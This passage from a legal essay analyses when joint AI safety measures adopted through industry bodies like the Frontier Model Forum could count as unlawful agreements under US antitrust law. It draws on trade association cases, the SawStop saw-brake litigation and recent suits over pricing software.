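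The court held that taking part in association meetings "where information is exchanged and strategies are advocated" does not suggest an illegal agreement. Otherwise, a plaintiff could infer a conspiracy from almost anything a trade association did. The Supreme Court had made a similar point in *Twombly* with the example of Adam Smith's pinmaker, who should not have to hire lawyers just because he belonged to the same guild as a competitor who charged the same price. The five developers' membership is therefore very weak evidence of an agreement, but their representatives' conduct in the meetings could be strong evidence. So could their joint approval of the brief, which also raises the separate question of when an association's recommendation is itself an agreement.

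The last factor was the market's behaviour. Guitar prices rose while sales fell, but the plaintiffs' figures covered all guitars, including cheap imports that were not part of the case, and nothing tied the increase to an agreement. In the AI example, a plaintiff would look for slower releases or higher prices after the five adopted the threshold, but would find neither if their models all clear the test.

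A federal court in California would probably dismiss a complaint based on these facts, but the guitar case is a less secure precedent than that suggests. Judge Harry Pregerson dissented because he thought the majority should have considered the factors together rather than one by one. He put particular weight on the FTC's allegations about the meetings, which the association had neither admitted nor denied, and on figures for 2006, when the number of guitars sold fell by nearly 10% and the average price rose by about 6%. The law firm Winston & Strawn's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Alleged Hub-and-Spoke MAP Conspiracy* (2015) adds that some readers may see a conflict with an earlier decision about e-books by the federal appeals court in New York, which accepted similar kinds of evidence. Plaintiffs can often choose where to sue. The guitar makers won, but the litigation was in its sixth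 year by the time the appeal ended, and the plaintiffs had already questioned the association's chief executive and seven current or former employees of the companies.

### California's lower bar for complaints

A plaintiff might do better under California's antitrust statute, the Cartwright Act. Assembly Bill 325 added a section on pleading that took effect on 1 January 2026, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 16756.1* (2026). Under this section, a plaintiff need only allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, not facts "tending to exclude the possibility of independent action". The rest of the bill concerns pricing algorithms, but this rule covers every conspiracy claim under the Act, including one about AI safety.

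Lawyers disagree about how much California's pleading rule changes the law. *AB 325 and SB 763*, in the legal newspaper Daily Journal, cites legislative committee notes that present the rule as a rejection of *Twombly*, and the law firm Alston & Bird (2025) calls it a lower bar. The law firm Morgan Lewis describes it more mildly, as a clarification, in *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025). That description has some merit, because *Twombly* requires only a plausible suggestion of agreement at the pleading stage. The Supreme Court reserved the requirement to exclude independent action for later stages of a case.

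In practice, however, the two standards can be hard to tell apart. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the guitar complaint because the facts fitted independent action just as well as a conspiracy, and it described plus factors as largely inconsistent with acting alone. A California judge applying the new rule could find both explanations plausible and let the case continue. This matters for safety measures because developers will nearly always have a plausible independent reason for adopting them. Even in California, matching conduct alone may not make a conspiracy plausible, so the five developers might still get the case dismissed, but they could be less sure of it.

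The new rule applies only to complaints and does not reduce what a plaintiff must eventually prove. Federal courts normally apply their own pleading rules to state-law claims, so defendants would try to move a case to federal court. The change raises a developer's expected legal costs but leaves its chance of losing at trial about the same.

### Changing one fact at a time

Small changes to the example can matter more than all six plus factors together. Suppose first that the five developers adopt the threshold after a meeting at which the chair asks each representative in turn whether their company will do so, and each says yes. The chair has sought a commitment, and each company has communicated one to its rivals. This is close to direct evidence of an agreement, and a plaintiff with the minutes would hardly need plus factors. The companies could no longer say that they had decided separately,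 but they could still argue that their agreement was reasonable, because a promise to run a test is at most a mild restraint.

The answer is less clear if the representatives only report what their companies have already done. A developer that mentions a threshold it published last week reveals nothing its rivals could not already read. Sharing a decision before publishing it is riskier, especially if the other companies have yet to decide, because they can then adjust their plans knowing what a competitor will do before the public does. A cautious body would ask members to publish their decisions before discussing them.

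Now suppose that one developer tells the other four it will apply the threshold if they do. If the others adopt it in response, each has accepted an invitation knowing that the plan depended on everybody joining, which is very close to what the distributors did in Texas. The first developer has not acted unilaterally, because it adopted the threshold at least partly in return for its rivals' promise to do the same.

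The analysis differs if the developer adopts the threshold first and reserves the right to drop it. The Ninth Circuit treated it as lawful for a firm in a concentrated market to raise its price, wait to see whether others follow, and cancel the increase if they don't, even though the firm obviously hopes they will. A developer that adopts a safeguard and later withdraws it because no rival followed behaves in much the same way. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks, which let the companies reconsider a safeguard if a competitor does without one, fit this pattern fairly well. Google's statement that its adoption "may depend" on others is closer to an offer, though it is public, vague and not addressed to any particular company.

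In the last variation, four developers adopt the threshold, the fifth refuses, and the others reproach it at the next meeting. They can say that its model is dangerous and that it ought to be ashamed without forming an agreement, because they are only expressing an opinion. But if they say that it is undercutting companies that kept their side of the bargain, they have more or less admitted that there was a bargain. In *Twombly*, the Supreme Court cited a commentator who thought a "sense of obligation" could indicate an agreement, and people seldom reproach a competitor for declining to do something optional. The worst outcome for all five is that the holdout gives in and tells the others so. The Court was persuaded by the same sequence in *Monsanto*, where a distributor refused, came under pressure and then announced that it would comply.

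### Safeguards that no firm would adopt alone

The biological test is an easy case because it is cheap. Safety bodies are potentially most useful for expensive measures, but adopting these together raises a problem under the law on plus factors. If a safeguard costs so much that no developer would adopt it alone, five developers that adopt it together have all acted against their individual interests, which is one of the strongest kinds of evidence that they agreed.

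A little algebra shows where the problem begins. Let *b* be what a safeguard is worth to a developer for its own reasons, and *c* what it costs to carry out. Let *L* be the profit the developer loses to its rivals if it adopts the safeguard and they do not. Let *G* be the profit it could take from them by skipping the safeguard when all of them have adopted it, and assume that *G* is smaller than *L*. There are three possibilities:

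- If *b* > *c* + *L*, the developer adopts the safeguard whatever its rivals do.
- If *c* + *G* < *b* < *c* + *L*, it adopts the safeguard only if it expects them to adopt it too.
- If *b* < *c* + *G*, it does better without the safeguard even when all the others have it, and only a binding commitment or a law will change its mind.

Suppose *b* is $50 million and *c* is $10 million. A short test that would lose the developer $20 million in business if it acted alone is worth running whatever other developers do, because the total cost of $30 million is less than *b*. A two-month delay might lose the developer $100 million if it waited alone, but if all the others waited, it might gain only $20 million by going ahead. It would then wait if it trusted the others to wait. If going ahead would gain it $60 million, it would not wait even if it trusted them.

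Matching adoption is weak evidence of agreement in the first situation. It strongly suggests agreement in the last, where no developer would keep the safeguard unless something bound it to do so. The middle situation is harder to judge because a developer needs to believe that its rivals will follow. It might come to believe this by watching them, which is lawful, or by receiving their assurances, which may be unlawful. The Ninth Circuit said that it would suspect collusion if no reasonable manufacturer would have acted without assurances about the others. It also said that a firm may act first and hope that others follow, so long as it can reverse the move without losing much.

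Reversibility therefore matters for safety measures. A developer can adopt a threshold long before it has a model that comes near that level, and can revise the threshold if no rival follows. Adopting one risks little, so it does not suggest that the developer had assurances from rivals. A delayed release is harder to reverse, because customers who sign with a competitor in the meantime may not return. The escape clauses in the companies' frameworks reduce the risk of going first, which makes a safeguard easier to explain as an independent decision but also less dependable.

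The companies' best reply is that *b* is larger than a plaintiff would admit. A developer with a bad safety record may lose business customers, pay more for insurance and find it harder to hire researchers. If its model helps somebody commit mass murder, the developer could face ruinous lawsuits. Visible precautions may also persuade legislators not to impose stricter ones. None of these benefits depends on what a rival does, and courts have accepted much more ordinary business reasons, such as the size of a suburban cinema's audience. A plaintiff would also find it difficult to prove that a company has overvalued avoiding a disaster that has never happened.

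This reply works well for testing, security and most of what the Frontier Model Forum recommends. It weakens as the safeguard gets more expensive, because the lost business can grow without limit while the benefit to the developer's reputation does not. Some of the benefits can also become reasons against the safeguard. A company that alone delays a model may please its safety researchers but alarm its investors. And if legislators would judge the whole industry by its most careless member, a single careful developer can do little to hold off regulation, so this reason for adopting a safeguard depends on what rivals do.

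The reasons must also explain the similarities in the companies' conduct. Fear of lawsuits is a good explanation for why five developers all test for biological risks, but not for why they all chose the same figure or moved in the same month. A published recommendation, a regulator's deadline or a demand from a large customer can explain those similarities. The guitar makers benefited from having one dominant customer that wanted the same thing from all of them. An industry body is a less convincing source of outside pressure when the companies it pressures also run it.

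A company has to prove its reasons with evidence, and reasons its lawyers thought of after the complaint will count for little. The film distributors in Texas hurt their defense by not calling the executives who had made the decisions to testify. A developer would want a record, written before it knew its rivals' plans, of why the safeguard was worth having even if nobody else adopted it. Its staff could honestly write that about a test for biological risks, but it would be much harder to write about a six-month halt in training, because most of the case for halting is that the others would halt too.

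## When a trade association's recommendation counts as an agreement

The five developers could copy the threshold in the brief on biological testing only after their industry body published it, and their own representatives approved the text. They had therefore agreed about something before any of them decided what to do. This complicates the second premise of the argument for recommending, that a recommendation each firm adopts on its own is not an agreement.

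Competitors can make three agreements about a recommendation: to publish it, to follow it, or to penalise anyone who does not. An agreement to publish nearly always exists. Members can't deny this agreement by saying that the industry body is a separate organisation and wrote the document itself. In *American Needle v. National Football League* (2010), the Supreme Court held that 32 football teams were acting together when they licensed their logos through a company they jointly owned, because each team still had its own business interests. But Section 1 of the Sherman Act also requires a restraint of trade, and publishing advice often restrains nobody. An agreement to follow the advice limits each member's freedom directly. An agreement to penalise members who ignore it limits their freedom further, and is also good evidence that they had agreed to follow the advice.

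### Advice about prices and output

The hardwood makers in *American Column and Lumber Co. v. United States* (1921) had no written agreement on prices or production. Their association ran an "Open Competition Plan" whose 365 participants produced about a third of the country's hardwood. Each participant sent in daily reports of its sales and shipments, monthly figures for its production and stock, and its price lists. The association then sent all participants reports showing each sale, its price and the buyer's name. It also held frequent meetings, and its manager of statistics repeatedly warned members against overproduction. In its literature, the association denied that members had agreed to follow one another's practices, but said it expected them to follow their most intelligent competitors.

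A majority of the Supreme Court inferred an agreement to hold down production and raise prices. The plan had no fines, but the majority thought the "business honor and social penalties" it relied on worked better. The Court also noted that the reports went only to sellers, whereas a stock exchange publishes its prices to buyers as well. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, pointing out that nobody had coerced the members and each was still free to charge what it liked.

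Four years later, in *Maple Flooring Manufacturers Association v. United States* (1925), the Court ruled for an association of 22 flooring makers that also collected figures on sales, prices and stock. It combined the figures so that members could not identify one another's transactions, reported only past sales, and let the trade press publish the results. The members did not discuss future prices at their meetings. The association also gave them an average cost of production and a booklet of freight rates, from which they could easily have worked out a common price, but the government could not prove that they had. Both associations had agreed to share information, but the hardwood makers lost because the Court inferred a further agreement to act on it.

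*Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975) is closer to a modern recommendation. Lewis and Ruth Goldfarb were buying a house in Fairfax County, Virginia, and needed a lawyer to check the seller's title. The first lawyer they asked quoted the exact fee in the county bar association's schedule of recommended minimum charges. They wrote to 36 others, and none of the 19 who replied offered to do the work for less. The county association was voluntary and had never disciplined anybody for undercutting the schedule. But every lawyer in Virginia had to belong to the State Bar, which had issued an ethics opinion saying a lawyer who habitually charged less than the schedule was presumed guilty of misconduct.

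The Supreme Court held that this was price fixing. It said that a purely advisory schedule would have raised a different question, but this one had produced a rigid minimum price. Lawyers followed it partly because they feared discipline and wanted to respect their profession's norms, and partly because they were confident that other lawyers would not underbid them. The ruling depended on an agreement to follow the schedule, and the county association did not need its own penalty because the State Bar threatened discipline.

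Television stations chose whether to subscribe to the code at issue in *United States v. National Association of Broadcasters* (1982), but those that subscribed agreed to follow it. Among other things, the code limited advertising minutes per hour and barred commercials shorter than a minute from promoting two or more unrelated products. A company that wanted to advertise both its soap and its biscuits in 30 seconds therefore had to buy more time. A station that broke the code risked losing the right to display the association's seal. Judge Harold Greene found the rule on short commercials unlawful per se and left the limits on advertising minutes for trial.

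The association settled with the government before trial and then abandoned the whole code, including programme standards that the government had not challenged. In 1990, Congress gave the television industry a temporary antitrust exemption so that it could draw up voluntary guidelines on violence. The broadcasters' lawyers evidently no longer believed that calling guidelines voluntary was enough to avoid antitrust liability.

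These cases are weaker evidence against safety recommendations than they first appear, because they all concerned prices, production or the supply of advertising time. A brief on testing models concerns none of these, but a recommended waiting period before release would resemble the lawyers' fee schedule, because it would suggest a minimum delay just as the schedule suggested a minimum price.

### Advice about products and methods

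Associations have done better in court when they gave opinions on products. The American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry trade association, lets manufacturers put its monogram on equipment that meets its standards. Consolidated Metal Products made sucker rods, which connect the machinery at the top of an oil well to the pump at the bottom, and complained that the institute had shut it out of the market by delaying certification. In 1988, the federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled for the institute. Oil companies were free to buy rods without the monogram. An association that evaluates products does not break the law merely by failing to approve one, even if the failure is a mistake and some of the evaluators make competing products.

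The institute's members had agreed on a standard and a procedure for applying it, but they won because neither agreement stopped anybody from selling or buying a rod. Wisdom also worried that if manufacturers could sue over every unfavourable decision, judges would end up hearing appeals from engineering committees, and the fear of treble damages would discourage associations from writing useful standards.

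In *Schachar v. American Academy of Ophthalmology, Inc*, Judge Easterbrook (1989) went further, writing for the appeals court that the case should never have gone to trial. Eight eye surgeons who performed radial keratotomy, an operation that corrects short sight by making shallow cuts in the cornea, had sued the American Academy of Ophthalmology, an association of more than 9,400 eye doctors. In 1980, the Academy had endorsed a federal advisory council's description of the operation as "experimental" and issued a press release urging patients, doctors and hospitals to be cautious until researchers knew more. The surgeons claimed that the Academy's members had conspired to reduce demand for the operation, but a jury found for the Academy after a month-long trial.

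"There can be no restraint of trade without a restraint," Easterbrook began. The Academy had not told its members to stop performing the operation or to avoid colleagues who did, and it had not disciplined anyone. It also had not asked hospitals to forbid the operation or insurers to stop paying for it. One of the plaintiffs performed 1,181 of these operations in 1982 and 1,314 the next year. The plaintiffs might have had more patients if the Academy had kept quiet, but they had no right to its praise, and they could publish a reply if the press release was wrong.

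The decision helps a safety body, but on a different ground from the second premise. Easterbrook found that the Academy's members had left everybody free to ignore the advice, whatever they had agreed to do, so he did not need to find that they had made no agreement. An industry body that relies on this case is safer arguing that it imposed no restraint than that its members never agreed on anything, because the minutes of its board meetings would contradict the second claim.

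Easterbrook's reasoning also depended partly on the market, where thousands of eye doctors practiced and patients could easily find another surgeon if one stopped offering the operation. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, so a recommendation that persuaded all of them to withhold a product could leave customers with no other supplier. The Academy also mainly influenced the choices of patients and insurers, whereas an AI industry body that issues a safety brief is asking competitors to change what they themselves supply.

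A year later, the same appeals court reached the opposite result about another medical association. In the Seventh Circuit's *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1990), chiropractors challenged an ethical rule that told doctors not to associate professionally with practitioners whose methods had no scientific basis. The association had applied this rule to chiropractors as part of a campaign to contain and eventually eliminate their profession. The court upheld a finding that the association had organised an illegal boycott, though it accepted that two other medical bodies had acted independently. Both the Academy and the Medical Association had expressed doubts about a treatment, but the Medical Association had also told its members whom they could work with.

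### The remark in Allied Tube

The hardest statement to reconcile with these decisions is the Supreme Court's observation in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) that an agreement on a product standard is implicitly an agreement "not to manufacture, distribute, or purchase certain types of products". Taken literally, this would mean that approving almost any technical standard is agreeing to follow it, and that a safety body that recommended minimum protections would have organised a boycott of models without them.

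The case arose from the National Electrical Code, which the National Fire Protection Association publishes. The association is a private body that can't force anyone to obey the code, but Quimbee's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc* notes that many state and local governments adopted it with little change, and that many inspectors and contractors refused products that did not meet it. The code allowed steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires in buildings. Indian Head made plastic conduit and proposed that the code allow that too. Before the association's 1980 meeting, Allied Tube and other steel companies recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed 394 to 390. A jury awarded Indian Head $3.8 million before trebling, and Judge Lumbard and his colleagues restored that verdict on appeal.

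The Supreme Court had to decide whether the steel companies were immune from antitrust law because they were trying to influence legislation, and it held that they were not. Its remark about product standards explained why courts examine standard-setting, but the Court did not hold that every standard is an unlawful agreement. It added that standards based on expert judgment can benefit competition if fair procedures stop interested members from distorting them. It also said that joint efforts to enforce a standard deserve stricter scrutiny than an agreement on what the standard should be. A year later, Easterbrook cited the remark about product standards as an example of the enforcement missing from the eye surgeons' case.

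That reading protects most recommendations, but under Allied Tube, calling a standard voluntary does not always prevent liability. Indian Head recovered damages for the stigma its product suffered in the market because the code left it out. It did not claim damages for what governments did after they adopted the code. A court can therefore award damages for harm caused by a standard that nobody is legally required to follow, at least if competitors rigged the vote.

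Suppose a safety body recommends that developers never publish the weights of models above a certain capability. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. A company whose business depends on publishing weights could cite Allied Tube and argue that its rivals had labelled its product unsafe. Its case would be weak if the body had consulted outside experts, given the company a chance to object and left buyers free to choose. It would be much stronger if the members all sold access to closed models and had packed the working group with their own staff.

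### The saw makers and the safety brake

One lawsuit, over table saws, involved both kinds of conduct. In 1999 Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer, invented a device that detects when a saw's blade touches a person, then stops the blade and pulls it down, so the user gets a nick instead of losing a finger. His company, SawStop, showed the device to manufacturers in 2000 and asked for a royalty of about 8% of the wholesale price. Several were interested. A Black & Decker employee called a licence "inevitable", and Ryobi sent SawStop a signed agreement in January 2002. By June, all the negotiations had failed.

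SawStop sued nearly two dozen companies in 2014, accusing them of three conspiracies. Judge Agee (2015) set out the allegations for the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Richmond, in *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Inc*. The first conspiracy allegedly began in October 2001, when saw makers met separately during the annual gathering of their trade association, the Power Tool Institute. SawStop alleged that the companies' representatives decided that either all of them should adopt the device or none should, and then chose none because they were worried about product liability. If one large manufacturer sold saws with the device, a customer injured by another company's saw could tell a jury that a safer design was available. If none of them did, they could all argue that the technology was not viable.

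A district judge dismissed the complaint, but the appeals court revived the boycott claim by two votes to one. SawStop had described a particular meeting, named at least six people who attended and explained how and why they reached their decision. The defendants controlled about 85% of the market, and SawStop also alleged that they had agreed not to leave a paper trail. The defendants objected that they had behaved differently, since some refused to negotiate while others made offers. Judge Agee answered that companies with a secret agreement might well use different excuses. The complaint alleged an actual agreement in detail, whereas the telephone customers in *Twombly* had relied on parallel conduct alone.

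Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson dissented. He argued that the manufacturers each had obvious reasons to reject the device, which was expensive and unproven and did not prevent kickback, another common cause of injury. He thought their different approaches to the negotiations made a conspiracy less likely, and that the majority had exposed companies to suspicion for attending ordinary trade meetings. His objection would be stronger if SawStop had alleged only a meeting and a series of refusals. But SawStop also alleged a vote, which the majority had to assume took place, and a vote by competitors on what each of them will buy is not ordinary association business.

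All three judges rejected SawStop's other two claims. In 2002, Gass had asked Underwriters Laboratories, a private organisation that writes safety standards, to require the device on all table saws. SawStop alleged that the manufacturers dominated the relevant panel and voted as a bloc to defeat the proposal. It also alleged that they later persuaded the organisation to adopt standards for blade guards that imposed needless costs on SawStop. The court concluded that these allegations described only normal participation in standard-setting. SawStop did not allege that the manufacturers had broken the organisation's procedures, packed a meeting or threatened anybody. The panel's decision denied SawStop the chance to make its competitors use the device, but SawStop could still sell its own saws with the organisation's seal of approval.

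The manufacturers opposed the device both on the standards panel and at the trade meeting, probably for similar reasons. On the panel, they voted on what a published document should require of the whole industry, and each company could still have bought the device afterward. At the trade meeting, if SawStop's account was right, they decided together what each company would do. Members of a safety body may likewise argue about whether a safeguard belongs in a recommendation, and even vote against it for selfish reasons, but they should not agree among themselves on whether to adopt the safeguard.

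SawStop never got a trial. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the manufacturers' appeal on 20 June 2016, according to *Black & Decker (U.S.), Inc. v. SD3, LLC and SawStop LLC* (2016) by WLF, a legal foundation that had supported the manufacturers. Judge Hilton (2016), in *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.), Inc*, then dismissed the boycott claim because SawStop had missed the four-year deadline for antitrust suits. SawStop had lost its licensing deals by June 2002, and its founders had been saying in newspapers and courtrooms ever since that the industry had colluded. The appeals court unanimously upheld the dismissal in 2018, without deciding whether the manufacturers had organised a boycott or whether it would have been illegal.

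On the evidence recounted in *SD3 II LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Incorporated* (Agee, 2018), viewed in the light most favourable to SawStop, the institute's members voted at their 2001 meeting and agreed to pool their test data and work together on a rival technology. Two years later, they announced a joint research venture through the Justice Department, under the same statute that MLCommons uses to limit its exposure to treble damages. The announcement helped the members, because the court held that it gave SawStop enough information to sue and that the four-year limitation period had therefore started by December 2003 at the latest. A body that publishes its members' joint work gives potential plaintiffs information, but also limits how long they can wait to sue.

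The manufacturers had also received the standard legal advice. By Gass's account, the institute's lawyer told them after a demonstration of the device in November 2000 that they could not collude and had to make their own decisions. They then all went into another room. Nobody has proved what they discussed, but the episode shows that a statement about independent decisions means little if the members' conduct suggests otherwise.

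Neither the lawsuit nor the government made the device standard. SawStop began selling its own saws in 2004 and had taken in more than $150 million by the time of Hilton's ruling. Between 2009 and 2013 it refused to license the device to several of the companies it later sued, because it expected to lose sales to them. In 2017 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), a federal regulator, proposed that a saw should cut no deeper than 3.5 millimetres into a test probe representing a finger. In September 2025 the FTC called on the CPSC to drop the rule, arguing that it would harm competition by forcing manufacturers to use one company's patented technology. The CPSC withdrew the proposal later that month (Federal Register, 2025). Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’* reports a consumer group's estimate that saw blades injure 54,850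 Americans a year and cause 4,000 amputations.

AI developers could have the same motive that the saw makers allegedly had. Once one company uses an expensive safeguard, the victim of an accident involving another company's model can point to it as proof that the safeguard was practical. Developers would therefore have a reason to prefer that nobody adopts it first. A working group can probably report that a safeguard is unreliable or too expensive, since that is an opinion about a technology. But if its members also tell one another that they will all hold off on using the safeguard, they have made the kind of agreement that SawStop alleged. The likely plaintiff is a start-up that sells the safeguard, such as a monitoring tool or a method of marking AI-generated video, because it would have lost enough business to make a lawsuit worthwhile.

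### What turns a recommendation into an agreement

Members come closest to an agreement when they assure one another of what they will do. Each lawyer in Fairfax County could count on the others not to undercut the fee schedule, even though they had never promised one another to follow it. A safety body could create the same confidence by circulating a list of members that intend to adopt a practice.

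Monitoring is harder to avoid, because an industry body will want to know whether anyone uses its advice. The hardwood and flooring cases suggest that it should collect information about the past, combine the answers and publish the result for everyone. Combining answers works less well for a body as small as the Frontier Model Forum. An average hides much less about six AI developers than about 22 flooring makers, because each developer can subtract its own answer and guess at the rest from public documents. The subject of the report also matters. Knowing that a rival ran a biological test last year does not help a company set its prices, but knowing how long the rival's current tests will take could help it time a release.

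Sanctions carry more antitrust risk than monitoring because they can both be evidence of an agreement and restrain trade on their own. Sanctions need not be formal. The Supreme Court counted social penalties against the hardwood makers, and Easterbrook noted that the eye doctors' Academy did not "even scowl" at members who performed the operation. An AI industry body might therefore create legal risk by publishing a list of members that had ignored a recommendation, especially if it meant to shame them into complying. An outside charity or newspaper could publish the same list with much less risk, since it does not compete with the companies and has made no agreement with them.

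Expulsion is the most obvious formal sanction. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court declined to treat a buying cooperative's expulsion of a member as automatically illegal, saying courts should do so only if the cooperative had market power or controlled something its members needed to compete. An AI developer would suffer little harm from losing a seat on a committee that writes briefs, but could suffer more from losing access to the Forum's information about attacks on models. The Forum would therefore take a larger risk if it made compliance with its briefs a condition of membership rather than of a committee seat.

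Pressure on customers or suppliers can exclude even a company that never joined the association. The eye surgeons lost largely because the Academy had not pressured hospitals or insurers. In AI, the most effective pressure would be restricting access to computing power. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all members of the Forum, run the world's largest cloud businesses. Any one of them can decide for its own reasons to require safety tests from the developers that rent its computers. But if the three agreed through the Forum to refuse service to a developer that ignored a recommendation, that would be a boycott by companies that also compete with the developer.

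Loss of certification can have the same effect if the certificate matters enough. The American Gas Association refused its seal of approval to a company that made gas burners, and its utility members would not supply gas for burners without the seal. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), the Supreme Court allowed the company to sue because customers could not use a burner without gas. Consolidated Metal lost its case because oil companies could still buy a rod that lacked the monogram. MLCommons' benchmarks and the Coalition for Secure AI's promised scorecard are much more like the monogram, so long as each buyer decides for itself how much weight to give a bad score. They would become more like the gas seal if cloud providers that belong to those bodies agreed to host only models that passed.

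## Recent cases on pricing software, climate alliances and advertisers

Most of the trade association cases are decades old, but businesses still defend themselves by saying that each decided independently. Since 2023, hotels and landlords have used this defence for software that suggests prices, insurers and fund managers for climate alliances, and advertisers for a shared standard on the content their adverts appear beside. Several have won in court, though often on other grounds. Two climate alliances and the advertisers' group closed even though no court had ruled against them.

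### Pricing software that users can overrule

A hotel or landlord that uses pricing software continually sends the program its prices and bookings. The program forecasts demand, checks competitors' prices, and recommends a price for each room or flat, often every day. A manager can accept the recommendation or enter a different price. If the program uses only the customer's own records and public prices, it does roughly what a consultant with several clients in the same town would do. If it also uses confidential records from competing customers, each of them gets advice based partly on its rivals' data, which is similar to what the hardwood makers' association did by post.

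In 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC argued in two cases that the freedom to reject a recommendation is no defence if competitors have agreed to start from it. The cases were *Duffy v. Yardi*, a suit by tenants in Washington state, and one about casino hotels in Atlantic City. The economics support their argument. Suppose two landlords would each have asked $2,000 a month on their own, but agree to start from a recommended $2,200 and then take off 5% to fill their flats. Their tenants pay $2,090, which is less than the recommended rent but $90 more than the landlords would have asked without the agreement.

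The agencies also had a precedent from 1960, when the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of a Northern California car dealers' association that had circulated a price list to its members. No dealer had to charge the listed prices, but the dealers had agreed to use them as a starting point. The agencies' position therefore requires an agreement among competitors, and a popular recommendation is not enough by itself.

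In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit issued its opinion in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, reproduced on FindLaw. Guests at hotels on the Las Vegas Strip complained that room prices rose after Caesars, Wynn and several competitors all licensed GuestRev, a pricing program sold by Cendyn. The hotels had adopted the program over about ten years, beginning with Caesars in 2004. The trial judge found no facts suggesting that the hotels had agreed with one another to use the program or follow its advice, and the guests dropped their appeal on that point. They argued instead that Cendyn's separate contracts with each hotel together restrained trade.

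The court disagreed, because each contract obliged a hotel to pay for advice but left it free to set its own prices and to buy advice elsewhere. It compared Cendyn to a market research firm with several hotels as clients. If the hotels all learn that guests like to sleep late, they may all start charging for a late check-out, but they have as much reason as before to compete for guests. The plaintiffs cited Cendyn's marketing claim that customers accepted 90% of its recommendations. The court answered that a hotel might accept most recommendations because it trusted them or wanted to save effort. The court also considered it irrelevant that hotels could set the program to "autopilot", which uploads its prices automatically.

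The court limited its decision in footnotes. Hotels that agreed among themselves to follow non-binding recommendations could still be liable for price fixing. The analysis might also change if a vendor shared one hotel's confidential information with the others, which the guests had not alleged. And the court left open whether a firm restrains trade by giving a third party binding control of its prices. The American Antitrust Institute, which advocates stronger enforcement, urged the full court to reconsider (*AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panels Algorithmic Collusion Opinion*). The court refused in December 2025, according to Law360's *Gibson, et al. v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al*. Baker McKenzie's *United States Ninth Circuit on Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) notes that the Justice Department takes a stricter view and that other appeals courts could rule differently.

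*Gibson* helps safety bodies in one respect. A body that publishes a sound test hopes every member will use it, and the court did not treat a high acceptance rate as a sign that users had given up their freedom to decide. But the hotels bought their advice from an outsider, while the car dealers got theirs from their own association, as members of the Frontier Model Forum do. A safety body could not distinguish itself from the car dealers by who wrote the advice, so it would have to rely on the difference between a price list and a safety test, and on the absence of any agreement to follow the advice.

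### RealPage and Yardi

RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, lacked Cendyn's best defence because its program used confidential data from competing landlords. Tenants brought class actions, and in December 2023 a federal judge in Nashville, Waverly Crenshaw, allowed the main one to proceed. The evidence of an agreement he found most persuasive was that each landlord gave RealPage its data knowing that competitors were doing the same and that RealPage would use the pooled data to advise them all. He applied the rule of reason instead of the per se rule, partly because the tenants had not alleged that landlords handed over complete control of their rents. The landlords' freedom to reject recommendations therefore helped them get a more favourable test, but was not enough to have the case dismissed. In 2025, more than two dozen defendants agreed to pay over $140 million to settle.

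The Justice Department filed its own suit in August 2024, objecting to both the shared data and the features that pressured landlords to follow the recommendations. According to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, the program had features designed to limit rent decreases and align competitors' prices, and RealPage hosted meetings where competing managers shared sensitive information.

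RealPage agreed to a settlement in November 2025, subject to a judge's approval. Newsday reported that the company did not have to pay damages or admit wrongdoing. Under the terms listed in WRE News' *RealPage Reaches Settlement with DOJ Over Rent Collusion Case*, RealPage must remove or redesign the features that limited price cuts or aligned prices, stop surveying the market for confidential information, and accept a court-appointed monitor. *DOJ’s RealPage Settlement*, a note by the law firm Fenwick, explains that the settlement sets separate limits on the data the program uses to calculate a rent and the data RealPage uses to train the underlying models. RealPage may still recommend rents to landlords who compete with one another.

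The settlement is a negotiated agreement, not a ruling, but its terms suggest that the government cared most about the sharing of confidential information and the pressure to comply. The terms targeted both but let the recommendations continue. A safety body would add similar pressure if it required members to justify to one another every departure from a brief, even if each member could still ignore the brief.

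In the litigation over Yardi, a competitor of RealPage, much has depended on the stage a case has reached. In *Duffy*, tenants alleged that ten landlords had agreed to share confidential data with Yardi to raise rents. Judge Robert Lasnik refused to dismiss the case in December 2024. He reasoned that Yardi had in effect invited landlords to trade their data for higher rents without fear that competitors would undercut them, and that the landlords had accepted by using the program, much as the film distributors accepted the letter from Texas. He also treated the alleged scheme as per se price fixing, which Holland & Knight (2024) called a departure from all earlier decisions on pricing algorithms.

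Ten months later, Yardi won a similar case, *Mach v. Yardi*, in a California state court. Yardi had produced evidence early in discovery about how its software worked, and the judge granted it summary judgment. This was the first suit over algorithmic price fixing to be decided at that stage, according to Inside Class Actions' *California Court Rejects First Algorithmic Price Fixing Case to Reach Summary Judgment* (2025). Yardi (2025) said in its statement on the ruling that the software does not, and by design cannot, use one client's confidential prices to advise another.

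The two rulings are consistent, because Judge Lasnik had to assume that the tenants' allegations were true, while the California judge could consider evidence. A defendant with good evidence can therefore still face long, expensive litigation. Yardi's evidence ended the California case, but only after 20 months, and *Duffy* continued. Law360 reported that landlords from outside Washington state got out of *Duffy* in March 2026 because the court had no jurisdiction over them. That ruling did not decide whether they had agreed on anything.

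### Climate alliances

The Net-Zero Insurance Alliance, a group of insurers convened by the United Nations in 2021, required its members to have climate targets but let them choose their own. Under a protocol introduced in January 2023, members had to set and disclose these targets by the end of July. InvestmentNews' *GOP attorneys general go after climate-minded insurers* quotes the alliance's statement that members would "independently set" their targets. The Frontier Model Forum's membership terms similarly require a firm to publish guidelines for evaluating its models but let it decide what they contain.

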